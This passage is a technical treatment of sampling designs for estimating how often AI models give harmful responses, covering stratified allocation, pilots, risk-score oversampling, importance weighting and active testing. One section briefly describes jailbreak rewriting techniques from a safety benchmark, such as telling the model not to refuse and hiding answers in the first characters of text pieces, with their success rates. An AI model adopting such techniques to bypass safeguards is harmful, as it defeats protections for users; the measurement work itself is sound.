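$$n_k = n\,\frac{W_k\sigma_k}{\sum_j W_j\sigma_j}.$$

Write $\bar\sigma = \sum_k W_k\sigma_k$ for the average standard deviation. Putting these sample sizes into the variance formula gives

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{Ney}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \frac{W_k^2\sigma_k^2\,\bar\sigma}{W_k\sigma_k} = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Neyman allocation minimizes the variance for a given total sample size. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\left(\sum_k W_k^2\sigma_k^2/n_k\right)\left(\sum_k n_k\right) \ge \left(\sum_k W_k\sigma_k\right)^2$, and Neyman allocation reaches that bound.

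The gain over proportional allocation is the variance of the standard deviations themselves, $\sum_k W_k\sigma_k^2 - \bar\sigma^2 = \sum_k W_k(\sigma_k-\bar\sigma)^2$. The variance of a single label therefore has three parts:

$$p(1-p) = \bar\sigma^2 + \sum_k W_k(\sigma_k-\bar\sigma)^2 + \sum_k W_k(p_k-p)^2.$$

The variance under simple random sampling includes all three parts. Proportional allocation removes the third part, and Neyman allocation removes the second and third. In the example, the parts are 0.0368, 0.0184 and 0.0050, so Neyman allocation reduces the variance by 38.9% compared with simple random sampling.

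| Category | Harm rate | Standard deviation of a label | Labels, proportional | Labels, Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.407 | 100 | 212 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.375 | 100 | 195 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.250 | 100 | 130 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.232 | 100 | 121 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 0.181 | 100 | 95 |
| Help with violent crime | 2.9% | 0.168 | 100 | 88 |
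| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.113 | 100 | 59 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0.0% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The standard error of the overall rate is 0.82 percentage points under simple random sampling, 0.78 under proportional allocation and 0.64 under Neyman allocation. About 550 labels under Neyman allocation would give the same standard error as 900 under simple random sampling.

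The second and third parts can't be negative because they are averages of squares. Neyman allocation with known standard deviations is therefore never worse than proportional allocation, which is never worse than simple random sampling. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) state this ordering for large categories in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*.

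In very small samples, the reported variances can make stratifying look worse than random sampling when it is actually better. The course notes *Stratified Samples* (2012) describe three urns of 100 balls, of which 10, 20 and 30 are yellow. The notes give a variance of 0.00511 for a stratified estimate with ten draws from each urn, and 0.00497 for 30 random draws. They use the formula for estimating a variance from data, which divides by one less than the sample size. This raises the result more for three samples of ten than for one sample of 30. The exact variances are 0.00465 for the stratified estimate and 0.00482 for the random draws, so stratifying helps slightly.

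### When some labels cost more

Some categories need expensive reviewers. Let a label in category $k$ cost $c_k$, and let the total budget be $C$. The gain to compare is now the gain per unit of money, and making it equal across categories gives

$$n_k \propto \frac{W_k\sigma_k}{\sqrt{c_k}}, \qquad \operatorname{Var} = \frac{\left(\sum_k W_k\sigma_k\sqrt{c_k}\right)^2}{C}.$$

The online textbook chapter *Chapter 3 Stratification* gives the same rule for sample sizes. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* documents software that applies the rule once the user supplies the costs and variances.

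Because the rule divides by the square root of cost, a category whose labels cost four times as much gets half as many labels, relative to the rest, as it would if costs were equal. Suppose that responses about violent crime need a specialist at four units per label, that all other labels cost one unit, and that the budget is 900 units. If labels are allocated in proportion to $W_k\sigma_k$ alone, violent crime gets 68 labels and the overall standard error is 0.73 points. With the cost-based rule, violent crime gets 40 labels and the standard error is 0.70 points. If costs differ by less than a factor of two, ignoring them raises the standard error only slightly.

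### Categories with no observed failures

Neyman allocation gives no prompts to extremism or to help with non-violent crime, because their measured harm rates are zero and so their estimated variances are too. But those rates come from a finite set of prompts, and the true rates may not be zero. In production, about 5 per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses were extremist, and about 11 per 100,000 helped with non-violent crime. GPT-5.2 had failed on 7.7% of the Challenging Prompts about non-violent crime.

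With no labels in a category, the evaluator can only assume its rate. If the true rate in both unlabeled categories were 3%, the overall rate would be 7.1%, but an evaluator who assumed zero for both would expect to report 6.4%. That bias is slightly larger than the standard error of 0.64 points, and the evaluator could not detect it from the sample.

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum number of labels for each category. Reserving 30 labels for each of the two categories and dividing the other 840 by Neyman's rule still saves 34.5% of the variance if both rates really are zero. Thirty labels are too few to establish that a rate is very low, but they keep the estimate unbiased and would probably reveal a large change.

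Alternatively, the evaluator can smooth the planning rates so that none is zero. The OpenAI study applies Jeffreys smoothing to its forecasts, estimating the failure rate from $K$ failures among $N$ responses as $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$. No failures in 50 responses gives a smoothed rate of about 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the evaluator plans with these figures for both categories, each gets 46 labels. The smoothed rate is used only to plan the sample, and the final estimate still uses the rate observed in each category.

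Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a blunter version in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adding 0.75 to every category's estimated standard deviation and requiring at least one label per category. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no label can't exceed 0.5, so this moves the allocation much closer to proportional. Another option is to mix proportional and Neyman allocation directly. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, published by Statistics Canada, studies such mixtures and calls the halfway point the usual choice.

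| Division of the 900 labels | Variance saved | Fewest labels in any category |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 38.9% | 0 |
| Neyman with a minimum of 30 | 34.5% | 30 |
| Neyman with zeros smoothed to about 1% | 31.9% | 46 |
| Halfway between Neyman and proportional | 29.1% | 50 |
| Neyman with 0.75 added to each standard deviation | 18.9% | 80 |
| Proportional | 8.4% | 100 |

The minimum of 30 costs so little because the variance barely changes near the best division. If $n_k^*$ is the best number of labels for a category and $n_k$ the actual number, the variance exceeds its minimum by a fraction

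$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k\frac{(n_k-n_k^*)^2}{n_k}.$$

If every $n_k^*$ is within 20% of the actual $n_k$, the variance is at most 4% above its minimum. But $n_k$ is in the denominator, so giving a category far too few labels raises the variance much more than giving it a few too many. An evaluator who is unsure of a category's harm rate should therefore assume a higher one.

### Learning the rates from an older model or a pilot

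Neyman allocation requires the failure rate in each category, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure. The evaluator can use the previous model's rates instead. Planning the GPT-5.4 evaluation with GPT-5.2's rates and a minimum of 30 labels per category would have put 134 labels into non-violent crime, where GPT-5.4 had no failures, and too few into hate, where the rate had risen from 2.1% to 5.7%. This plan would still have saved 19% of the variance, more than twice as much as proportional allocation would have saved.

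The other substitute is a pilot, a small first sample used to plan the main one. The obvious procedure is to estimate each category's standard deviation from the pilot and put the estimates into Neyman's formula. This works with large pilots, but small ones can produce a very poor allocation.

In a pilot of 10 labels per category, an average of five or six of the nine categories would have no failures. The hate category would have none 56% of the time, and even harassment would have none 9% of the time. The formula would then assign no more labels to the categories without failures.

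The same procedure can also bias the estimate if the evaluator pools the pilot labels with the later ones. For hate, which has a true rate of 5.7%, suppose the evaluator stops after 10 labels if none is harmful and otherwise draws 110 more. An estimate of zero is then never corrected, while the later labels pull a high estimate down towards the true rate. The average estimate is only 2.8%, about half the true rate. The earlier guarantee of an unbiased estimate fails because the sample size depends on the labels. Estimating from the main sample alone avoids the problem, as long as that sample includes labels from every category.

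Morikawa and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much small pilots reduce accuracy. The simulated pool had five categories, with error rates ranging from 2% in the largest to 35% in the smallest. Using pilot estimates to divide the sample gave a mean squared error 4 to 38 times that of Neyman allocation with known standard deviations, depending on the budget. With equal allocation, which uses no pilot, the mean squared error was only 1.4 to 1.5 times that of Neyman allocation.

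They found the same pattern with a real classifier of online comments, where the disadvantage of using the pilot estimates instead of the ideal allocation grew from 1.3 times at 100 labels to 16 times at 2,000. This is probably because a category that gets no more labels after the pilot contributes the same error however large the budget is, while the error of the ideal allocation keeps falling.

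The TS-Neyman method chooses a category for each new label. It draws a plausible variance for every category from a probability distribution based on the labels so far, then samples from the category where those variances imply the largest gain in precision. A category with few labels has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is sampled again. The mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal in the simulation and 8% on the comments. The practical drawback is that the method needs each label back before it can choose the next prompt. Fogliato and colleagues point out that evaluators typically contract out the labelling and have it done all at once.

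Economists have studied the pilot problem in experiments that compare a treatment with a control, which are mathematically similar to sampling from two categories of equal weight. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, analyze the case where the main experiment grows without limit while the pilot stays small. They show that Neyman allocation can still be less precise than an even split, particularly when the two groups have similar variances or when outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that rare extreme values account for most of the variance. Rare harms have very high kurtosis. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 1% rate it is 98, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

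*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) proposes a cautious compromise. The evaluator computes a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and applies Neyman's formula to the midpoints. After a small pilot, the intervals are wide and their midpoints are close together, so the split stays nearly even. The split moves towards Neyman allocation only as the data rule out equal standard deviations.

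Yamin tested the cautious rule in simulations modelled on four field experiments. With a pilot of 30, dividing the sample according to the raw estimates gave an infinite average loss in six of nine settings, because one group sometimes got no observations. The cautious rule was never noticeably worse than the division it starts from without a pilot. With a pilot of 500 in a stratified design, the cautious rule achieved 47% of the possible gain, compared with 31% for the raw estimates.

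Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly $n^{2/3}$ observations, or about 100 out of 1,000. For 900 labels, that would be 93, or about 10 for each of the nine categories, which is too few to estimate rates like these. Yamin's result is for two groups and assumes the cautious rule, so the figure doesn't apply directly here. When harm is uncommon and there are many categories, dividing the sample using an older model's rates, with a generous minimum for each category, is probably better than relying on a small pilot.

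Fogliato and colleagues similarly recommend proportional allocation by default, based on experiments with image classifiers. When they estimated each category's standard deviation from a model's own confidence scores, Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. On one dataset, it gave too few labels to the images with the highest confidence scores, where accuracy in fact varied considerably. They suggest Neyman allocation as an option when the model's predictions are well calibrated, meaning that predicted rates match observed ones.

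### What changes when harm is rare

If all nine harm rates were 100 times lower, the harassment rate would fall to 0.21% and the overall rate to 0.064%.

| | Original rates | Rates divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a single label | 0.0602 | 0.000643 |
| Saved by proportional allocation | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| Saved by Neyman allocation | 38.9% | 35.4% |

When the rates are divided by 100, the saving from proportional allocation almost disappears, while the saving from Neyman allocation barely changes. Proportional allocation removes the variance that comes from squared differences between the rates. Those squares shrink by a factor of 10,000, but the variance of a single label, which is close to $p$, shrinks by a factor of only about 100. The saving as a share of the variance therefore falls by a factor of about 100.

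Neyman allocation depends on the standard deviations. When harm is rare, $\sigma_k$ is close to $\sqrt{p_k}$, so dividing every rate by 100 divides every standard deviation by about 10. Harassment still has about four times the standard deviation of self-harm, and the best division of the sample stays almost the same. The share of the variance that it saves approaches

$$1-\frac{\left(\sum_k W_k\sqrt{p_k}\right)^2}{\sum_k W_kp_k},$$

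which depends only on the ratios between the rates and on the weights.

For rare harms, taking a fixed proportion from each category barely improves the precision of the estimated overall rate. The gain comes from sampling some categories more heavily than others. With two categories of equal weight, Neyman allocation cuts the variance by about 21% when one rate is ten times the other, by 40% when it is a hundred times the other, and by at most half. The reduction can be much larger when the weights are unequal. For example, it is about 99% if all the harm falls in a category with 1% of the weight.

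Reducing the variance by a third is still not enough to measure a rate of 0.064% with 900 labels. A random sample of that size would contain 0.6 harmful responses on average. The relative error is 131% under simple random sampling and 106% under Neyman allocation.

### Why the choice of categories matters

Stratification reduces variance more when the categories better separate prompts that lead to harm from those that don't. Topics may separate them poorly. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark that rewrites harmful requests with 21 adversarial techniques. They tested four models on 8,877 rewritten requests, and the average unsafe rates for seven topics ranged from 18.3% for illegal activities to 23.6% for a category called "other".

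That range limits the possible saving, because the weighted variance of any set of numbers is at most a quarter of the square of their range, here $0.0532^2/4 = 0.0007$. The variance of a single label is about 0.165, so proportional allocation can save at most about 0.4%, however the topics are weighted. With equal weights it saves 0.2%. Neyman allocation could add at most another 0.2 percentage points, because labels in all seven topics have nearly the same standard deviation.

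These rates are averages over four models, and a single model's rates may vary more between topics. Kimi-K2.5's rates ranged from 27.2% to 36.2% over the six topics where it was the worst of the four. Even with that range, proportional allocation reduces the variance by less than 1%.

The rewriting techniques separate safe from unsafe responses far better. Telling the model not to refuse or give warnings produced unsafe responses 6% of the time. The most effective technique, which hides a short answer in the first characters of separate pieces of text, produced them 91% of the time. Based on Yang and colleagues' published counts, proportional allocation across the 21 techniques would reduce the variance by about 22%, and Neyman allocation would reduce it by about 25%.

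In this case, unlike with rare harms, proportional allocation achieves most of the available saving. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no label changes little at moderate rates, from 0.4 at a rate of 20% to 0.5 at 50% and back to 0.4 at 80%. When many rates are moderate or high, categories with very different rates can therefore have similar standard deviations. The optimal allocation gives the technique with a 91% rate fewer labels than its proportional share, because nearly all its responses are unsafe and its labels vary little.

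The same evaluator might therefore stratify by technique when testing a model against attacks and by topic when reporting to a policy team. If the sample is large enough, they can use each pair of topic and technique as a category.

Liu and colleagues measured the savings on a benchmark of exam questions. They sorted the questions into five categories by a small model's uncertainty about each answer, and then estimated a larger model's error rate. Averaged over five budgets, proportional allocation had 91.4% of the mean squared error of simple random sampling. Neyman allocation had 82.8% when it used the true standard deviations, and 83.7% when it used estimated ones with 0.75 added to each. Even with the true standard deviations, stratifying therefore reduced the mean squared error by only about 17%, although the categories were designed to predict wrong answers.

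### Reweighting after a random draw

Evaluators can still use the known category weights if they already have labels from a simple random sample or can sort prompts into categories only after drawing them. In post-stratification, they sort the random sample into categories, compute each category's harm rate, and average the rates using those weights.

In the earlier fraud and weapons example, a random sample with too many weapons prompts raised the expected estimate from 10% to 10.7%. Post-stratification gives the weapons rate its true weight of 20%, which brings the expected estimate back to 10%.

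The variance is close to that of proportional allocation, with a small extra term because the numbers in each category still vary by chance:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{post}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_k W_k\sigma_k^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_k (1-W_k)\sigma_k^2.$$

For nine equally weighted categories and 900 labels, the second term adds 0.9% to the first. Post-stratification therefore saves 7.5% of the variance in the original example, nearly as much as the 8.4% saved by fixing the numbers in advance. With the rates divided by 100, there is almost nothing to save, and the second term makes the variance about 0.8% higher than that of the plain sample share. Many small categories make the second term larger, and if the sample has no prompts from a category, the estimate is undefined until the evaluator merges that category with another.

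Post-stratification can't provide the additional saving from Neyman allocation, because the evaluator reweights only after labeling the randomly selected prompts.

Weighting by category can also reduce bias from a sampling frame that covers the population poorly, as the survey statistician Richard Valliant notes. If a log of conversations contains too few requests about self-harm, weights based on a better source can restore their share. The correction works only if the self-harm requests in the log resemble the missing ones.

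### Overall precision against precision in each category

The next table uses the nine original rates to show how many labels each of three goals requires: a standard error of 1 point for the overall rate, a standard error of 1 point for each category's rate, and a relative error of 20% for each category's rate.

| Category | Overall rate to 1 point | Each rate to 1 point | Each rate to 20% of its value |
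|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 87 | 1,659 | 94 |
| Graphic violence | 80 | 1,404 | 123 |
| Sexual content | 53 | 625 | 348 |
| Hate | 49 | 538 | 414 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 39 | 328 | 710 |
| Help with violent crime | 36 | 282 | 837 |
| Self-harm | 24 | 128 | 1,898 |
| Extremism | 0 | 0 | no finite number |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0 | 0 | no finite number |
| Total | 368 | 4,964 | 4,424 for the first seven |

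Estimating the rate in every category with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes more than 13 times as many labels as estimating the overall rate that precisely. Categories where harm is common need the most labels if the target is a fixed standard error, while a fixed relative error requires the most labels where harm is rare. The evaluator has to choose between these targets before dividing the sample, because a standard error of 1 point is little use for self-harm, whose rate is only 1.3%. The two categories with no failures need a different kind of interval, one that shows how high the rate could still be.

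Equal allocation is the natural choice when every category matters equally. Its cost depends on the weights. For $K$ categories the variance of the overall estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{equal}} = \frac{K}{n}\sum_k W_k^2\sigma_k^2.$$

If the standard deviations within categories are all equal, the variance under equal allocation is $K\sum_k W_k^2$ times the variance under proportional allocation. With equal weights, this factor is 1, so the two allocations give the same variance. With one category at 60% of the weight and eight at 5% each, the factor is 3.4, which is why the overall standard error in the earlier example rose from 1 point to about 1.8.

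The comparison of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 by usage is similar, since sexual content made up 86% of requests in the four categories compared. With Opus's failure rates, equal allocation would need 3.2 times as many labels as proportional allocation to estimate the usage-weighted rate with the same precision. It would also be far less precise than a simple random sample, because three quarters of the labels would go to categories with only 14% of the weight.

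Equal allocation needs fewer extra labels when the small categories are also the most variable. In the simulation by Morikawa and colleagues, the category with 1% of the pool had the highest error rate, and equal allocation needed only about 40% more labels than the ideal allocation.

A compromise is to divide the labels in proportion to the square root of each weight. In the example with one category at 60% and eight at 5% each, where every harm rate is 10%, this gives the large category 272 labels and each small one 78 or 79.

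| Division of the 900 labels | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, each small category |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.0 points | 4.5 points |
| Square root of weight | 1.2 points | 3.4 points |
| Equal | 1.8 points | 3.0 points |

The compromise allocation loses a little overall precision but keeps most of the improvement in the small categories. Morikawa and colleagues also advise setting minimum quotas and specifying the subgroup measures in advance, since an allocation designed to estimate a single average can leave too few samples in groups that matter for safety.

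The best division also depends on which harm the evaluator is measuring. A set of responses graded for both harassment and invented facts has a different Neyman allocation for each. An evaluator who reports many outcomes from one sample can't use the best allocation for all of them, and is usually better off staying close to proportional allocation unless one outcome clearly matters most.

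## Oversampling risky prompts when harm is rare

When the nine harm rates in the earlier example were divided by 100, Neyman allocation across topics reduced the variance by about 35%. An evaluator can reduce it far more with categories designed to separate risky prompts from safe ones. To build them, the evaluator runs a classifier that needs little compute over every prompt in the sampling frame. The classifier gives each prompt a risk score, which predicts how likely the response is to be harmful. Ranges of the score serve as strata, and the evaluator collects extra labels in the high-scoring strata.

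The classifier's score affects only which prompts the evaluator samples. Reviewers still decide whether each response is harmful, and the category weights correct for the oversampling. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

### What a good classifier can save

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 responses is harmful, and that a classifier flags 1% of traffic, which holds 90% of the harm. The harm rate is then 0.9% among flagged prompts and about 1 in 99,000 among the rest. A single label has a standard deviation of 0.0944 in the flagged part and 0.00318 in the unflagged part. Under Neyman allocation, the variance for $n$ labels is the squared weighted average of these, divided by $n$. The squared average is

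$$(0.01 \times 0.0944 + 0.99 \times 0.00318)^2 = 0.0000167.$$

The corresponding figure for simple random sampling is 0.0001, so Neyman allocation cuts the variance by 83%. Proportional allocation with the same two strata would cut it by 0.8%.

The saving depends heavily on how much of the harm the classifier catches:

| Share of harm in the flagged 1% | Share of labels for flagged prompts | Variance saved | Share of remaining variance from unflagged prompts | Labels for 10% relative error |
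|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 40% | 91% | 599,000 |
| 90% | 23% | 83% | 77% | 167,000 |
| 99% | 50% | 96% | 50% | 39,000 |

Simple random sampling would need about a million labels to reach the same relative error. Even with the 90% classifier, the evaluator needs more labels than most human review teams could supply.

For rare harm there is a simple approximation. If the flagged part has weight $W$ and holds a share $c$ of the harm, then

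$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{Ney}}}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{random}}} \approx \left(\sqrt{Wc} + \sqrt{(1-W)(1-c)}\right)^2.$$

When $W$ is small, this ratio can't fall much below $1-c$, the share of harm that the classifier misses. A classifier that catches half the harm can therefore reduce the variance by at most about half, however few prompts it flags.

This makes a classifier's precision, the figure usually reported, a poor guide to the saving. Nearly half the cases that Mishra and colleagues' classifiers flagged had harmful responses, which is encouraging, but the saving depends on how much harm lies outside the flagged cases. Evaluators can't measure that harm without labelling unflagged prompts, which is the expensive part, so they usually have to assume a figure based on an earlier model.

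### Why missed harm dominates the error

With 10,000 labels, Neyman allocation in the 90% example gives 2,309 to flagged prompts and 7,691 to unflagged ones. The evaluator can expect about 21 harmful responses in the flagged sample and 0.08 in the unflagged sample.

In about 93% of such samples, the reviewers find nothing harmful among the unflagged prompts. The estimate is then around 0.9 per 10,000, and its calculated standard error is about 0.2, because the sample shows no variance among the unflagged prompts. The true standard error is 0.41. In the other 7%, a single harmful response among the unflagged prompts adds 1.3 per 10,000 and more than doubles the estimate. The estimate is right on average, but most samples give a figure that is slightly too low and looks more precise than it is.

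The next table shows what happens if the evaluator sends even more labels to the flagged prompts, where the harmful responses are. The last two columns give the variance as a multiple of the variance under simple random sampling.

| Share of labels for flagged prompts | Harmful responses expected in 10,000 labels, if 90% caught | Variance if 90% caught | Variance if 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
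| 1% (proportional) | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 23% | 21 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 45 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 81 | 1.00 | 4.96 |

Sending 90% of the labels to the flagged prompts finds 81 times as many harmful responses as random sampling, but does not estimate the harm rate more precisely. The same is true in general when harm is rare and each stratum's share of the labels equals its share of the harm. For rare harm, the variance is close to $\sum_k W_k^2 p_k/n_k$, and setting $n_k = nW_kp_k/p$ reduces this sum to $p/n$, as in random sampling.

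A red team looking for examples of failures should concentrate on flagged prompts, but an evaluator estimating a harm rate should oversample them less, especially if unsure how well the classifier works. Giving flagged prompts 10% of the labels works nearly as well as the best split if the classifier catches 90% of the harm, and much better than an even split if it catches only 50%.

### Weighting each prompt separately

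The evaluator can also give every prompt its own chance of selection. The standard estimator for such samples is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. For a frame of $N$ prompts, where prompt $i$ enters the sample $S$ with probability $\pi_i$, it is

$$\hat R_{\text{HT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{h_i}{\pi_i}.$$

A prompt with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50 prompts when it is selected, so on average it contributes exactly $h_i$ and the estimate is unbiased. This requires only that every prompt has some chance of selection. If the evaluator leaves out all prompts below a certain risk score, weighting cannot correct for the omission.

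Stratified sampling is the special case in which all prompts in a stratum have the same $\pi_i$. If the frame in the example holds 10 million prompts, each labelled response counts as 43 prompts in the flagged part and 1,287 in the unflagged part.

Importance sampling expresses the same idea in terms of probability distributions. Let $t(x)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ in the target distribution and $q(x)$ the probability with which the evaluator draws it. The estimate from $n$ independent draws is

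$$\hat R_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{t(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h_i.$$

The ratio $t(x)/q(x)$ is the prompt's importance weight. Averaging the weighted harm outcomes over draws from $q$ cancels the $q$ in the denominator and leaves the target harm rate.

When harm is rare, the variance has a convenient form:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{IS}}}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{random}}} \approx \text{the average of } \frac{t(x)}{q(x)} \text{ over harmful responses in the target distribution.}$$

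Oversampling a harmful prompt tenfold gives it a weight of 0.1, which lowers this average. A harmful prompt that the evaluator undersamples has a large weight, and a very small number of those can cancel all the gains. Suppose the evaluator draws 99% of the harm at ten times its natural rate and the remaining 1% at a thousandth of its natural rate. The average weight is

$$0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10.1.$$

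The classifier classifies 99% of the harm correctly, but the estimate has ten times the variance of an estimate from a random sample. The evaluator would probably not notice, because a typical sample contains none of the prompts with large weights.

The simplest protection against large weights is to draw some of the sample from the target distribution itself. If the evaluator draws each prompt at random from the target with probability 0.1 and otherwise uses the risk scores, no weight can exceed 10. In the example, this reduces the variance by 79% instead of increasing it tenfold.

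The best drawing probabilities also rise less than proportionally with risk. If the risk score $r(x)$ is each prompt's true probability of harm, the variance is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $t(x)\sqrt{r(x)}$. Drawing in proportion to $t(x)r(x)$ gives the same variance as random sampling, for the same reason that allocating labels by share of harm does.

A common check on the weights is Kish's effective sample size, $\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2/\sum_i a_i^2$, where $a_i$ is the weight of the $i$th label. If 999 labels have weight 1 and one has weight 1,000, the formula gives about 4, which is a useful warning. But it doesn't account for whether the weights are related to harm. In the stratified example with 10,000 labels, it gives about 7,800, although the estimate is as precise as one from almost 60,000 random labels. Calculating the variance from the weighted labels is better, with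 extra care where a stratum has no harmful responses.

### Evidence from tests of accuracy

Most tests of risk-based sampling estimate how often a model gives wrong answers. They show whether an easily computed score can predict failures well enough to reduce the number of labels needed, but wrong answers are usually much more common than harmful ones.

The general framework comes from Fogliato and colleagues, who estimated an image classifier's accuracy on many tasks. They predicted the chance that each answer was right, then grouped images with similar predictions into ten strata. They proved that, under proportional allocation and with accurate predictions, the best strata are those that minimise the spread of predictions within each stratum. Compared with random sampling, precision did not improve on one dataset but rose about fivefold on another and tenfold on a third. Strata worked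 better when the predictions came from a larger, more accurate model than when they came from the model under test.

Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than random sampling in the experiments described earlier, and Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation by default. That advice does not apply when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, proportional allocation is safe mainly because it is almost exactly as precise as random sampling.

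Liu and colleagues formed the five uncertainty categories described earlier by having the smaller model answer each exam question ten times and grouping the answers by meaning. The spread across these groups, called semantic entropy, is zero if all ten answers agree and high if they are scattered. Sampling from these strata with an approximate Neyman allocation reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% at 70 labels. The method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to match the precision of random sampling, depending on the benchmark, and 22.9% fewer on average.

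Both methods choose all the prompts before any labelling. Active testing, in its usual form, chooses them one at a time, with the help of a "surrogate" model that predicts the correct labels. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made this cheaper by giving the surrogate a few labelled examples at the start and then leaving it fixed. The method draws each item with probability proportional to the error the surrogate expects the tested model to make. For the $m$th of $M$ labels from a pool of $N$ items, let $g_m$ be the chance the item would have had if all unlabelled items were equally likely, divided by the chance the method actually gave it. The estimator multiplies the observed error by

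$$1 + (g_m-1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

The formula corrects for both the uneven selection probabilities and the shrinking pool. If all remaining items have the same chance of being selected, $g_m$ and the weight both equal 1.

On four text-classification tasks, active testing typically reduced the estimation error by 25% to 50%. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for testing a 70-billion-parameter model. One of the tasks was recognising hate speech, but it measured how well the model classified other people's sentences, not how safe the model was.

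Active testing lost its advantage in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the testing of a model of the same size on film reviews, and the reason matters for harm rates. Berrada and colleagues looked at the 136 reviews where the tested model's loss was highest and found that 67% had the wrong label. Removing them fixed the problem. A strong surrogate probably agrees with the tested model on such reviews and predicts no error, so active testing rarely selects them. When it does select one, that review has both a large error and a large weight.

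Liu and colleagues then adapted this estimator to written answers and found that it did no better than random sampling, even with semantic entropy as the score. They attribute this to the weights on individual items, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model. Stratifying reduces this problem because every item in a stratum has the same chance of selection.

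It is also possible to use strata and importance weights together. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, give each stratum its proportional share of labels and use a risk score to choose items within it. With $\hat R_{\text{IS},k}$ for the importance-sampling estimate in stratum $k$, the overall estimate is

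$$\hat R_{\text{SIS}} = \sum_k W_k\,\hat R_{\text{IS},k}.$$

The paper estimates the error rates of six classifiers. The table gives each method's precision relative to random sampling, so a value of 2 means half the mean squared error of random sampling.

| Dataset | True error rate | Labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
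| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (smaller set) | 3.78% | 80 | not given | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The gains are largest for the two classifiers with the lowest error rates, as the theory predicts. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling did slightly worse than random sampling on its own but better than random sampling when strata were added. On the smaller set of digits, adding strata made importance sampling worse.

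The combined method allocates labels proportionally across strata, so it can't give extra labels to a risky stratum. It makes most sense with topics as the strata and a risk score inside each topic. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also raise the score to a power, often 0.25 or 0.5, to keep the weights from becoming extreme.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest uses risk scores to measure real harm in users' posts rather than in AI responses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had been running daily for over a year. For each policy, the system estimates the share of all views that went to content violating it.

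Each day the system draws a random sample of posts. A post with $C$ views and risk score $s$ gets a sampling weight of

$$w = C^{\nu}\left(s^{\gamma}+\epsilon\right).$$

With $\nu = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the system samples by views alone. Raising $\gamma$ concentrates the sample on risky posts. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every viewed post eligible for selection. Posts without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content isn't left out. A language model then labels the sampled posts, and the estimator weights each post by the inverse of its probability of selection.

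The risk scores come from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its rules, and these models change over time. Because the estimator uses the actual sampling probabilities, worse scores should widen the intervals without shifting the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues update the scoring model, they compare estimates made with the old and new scores. Other evaluators could easily do the same.

In three policy areas, using risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 compared with sampling by views alone. When violations are rare, the variance of the estimated rate can fall by at most about the same factor, and it falls that much only if all violating posts are oversampled equally. The true rates are confidential, and the paper doesn't report the variance ratio for production data.

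In the paper's simulation, 0.5% of posts break the rules. Their average risk score is 0.8, compared with 0.2 for other posts. The published settings imply that sampling by score should raise the share of violating posts about 3.9-fold and cut the variance by about 72%, or 3.6-fold. The two factors are close because nearly all violating posts have high scores. In the worked example above, Neyman allocation raised the share of harmful responses 21-fold but cut the variance only sixfold.

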